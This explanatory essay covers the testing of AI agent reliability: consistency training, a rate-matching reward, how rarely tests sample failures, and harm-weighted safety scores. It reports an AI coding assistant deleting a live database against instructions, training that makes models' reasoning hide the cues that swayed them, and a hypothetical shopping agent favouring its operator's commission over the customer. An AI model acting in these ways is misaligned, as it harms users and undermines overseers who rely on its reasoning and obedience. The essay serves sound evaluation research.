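Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading cue. They trained two models with BCT on one kind, an argument for a wrong option, and both then followed that cue less often. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on the other five kinds, but GPT-OSS-20B did not improve on them on average, and it got worse on the only cue that involved an earlier turn of conversation.

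BCT also had a side effect that a consistency score wouldn't measure. After training, when a cue still changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the cue less often than before. BCT trains the model to reproduce answers to prompts without a cue, and those answers never mention one. A reader of the model's reasoning would therefore be less likely to spot what had influenced it.

The researchers propose training on how often the model follows the cue instead of on its exact words. Suppose it picks the suggested option in 40% of its answers with the cue and 5% without it. Each answer to the prompt with the cue earns:

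reward = −(rate with cue − rate without cue) × (1 if the answer follows the cue, otherwise 0, minus the rate with cue)

An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and one that ignores it gets −0.35 × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can still mention the cue.

On the five kinds of cue not used in training, this method matched BCT for Llama and beat it for GPT-OSS, and neither model mentioned those cues significantly less often. GPT-OSS did mention the trained cue less often, so the method doesn't fully prevent the problem. It also needs far more computation per question because the model has to answer every prompt 128 times.

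Developers may soon apply consistency training more widely. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends it to other parts of a model's internal activity and to attacks spread over several turns. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to give the same answer across paraphrases. Testers of a model trained this way will need paraphrases from a different source, on tasks the model hasn't trained on, as well as edits that should change the answer.

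### Failures the tests rarely sample

A test can also miss failures because they are rare. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent runs without a failure, so a perfect result on 300 runs only rules out failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A company that handles 10,000 requests a day could still see 100 failures daily. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

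The runs must also be independent, which repeated runs of the same task are not. An agent that passed all 26 verified τ-bench tasks every time, no matter how many times it repeated them, could still fail about 11% of similar tasks.

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the reliability standards of some other industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, confirming that rate would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or over 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

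Consistency scores don't measure how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues list a real incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A consistency test would count that as one failed run, the same as a misspelled name.

Their separate safety score does take harm into account:

safety = 1 − share of runs that break a rule × average severity of those violations

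Severity is 0.25 for low harm, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-harm violation in 20% of runs therefore scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95, the same as one that commits a high-harm violation in 5% of runs (1 − 0.05 × 1). A company would probably prefer the first agent, so it needs to see the number of high-harm violations as well as the score.

The tests also cover a narrow range of conditions. Rewordings stay close to the original request, and automatically generated ones may not resemble what real users write. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and left out deliberate attacks. A refund agent that handles every paraphrase correctly might still follow an instruction hidden in a customer's attachment.

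Conditions change after deployment too. A company may move its database, a supplier may change the format of its data, or a provider may update the model. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals, since reliability can decline without anyone noticing. How much a decline matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

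Even an agent that passes all these tests may not do what its user wants. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate about its own chances of success while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Suppose a shopping agent always picks the product that pays its operator the highest commission. It makes the same choice however the customer words the request, and it switches to a cheaper product when the customer lowers the budget. Testers would find the problem only by comparing its choices with the products that best suit the customer.
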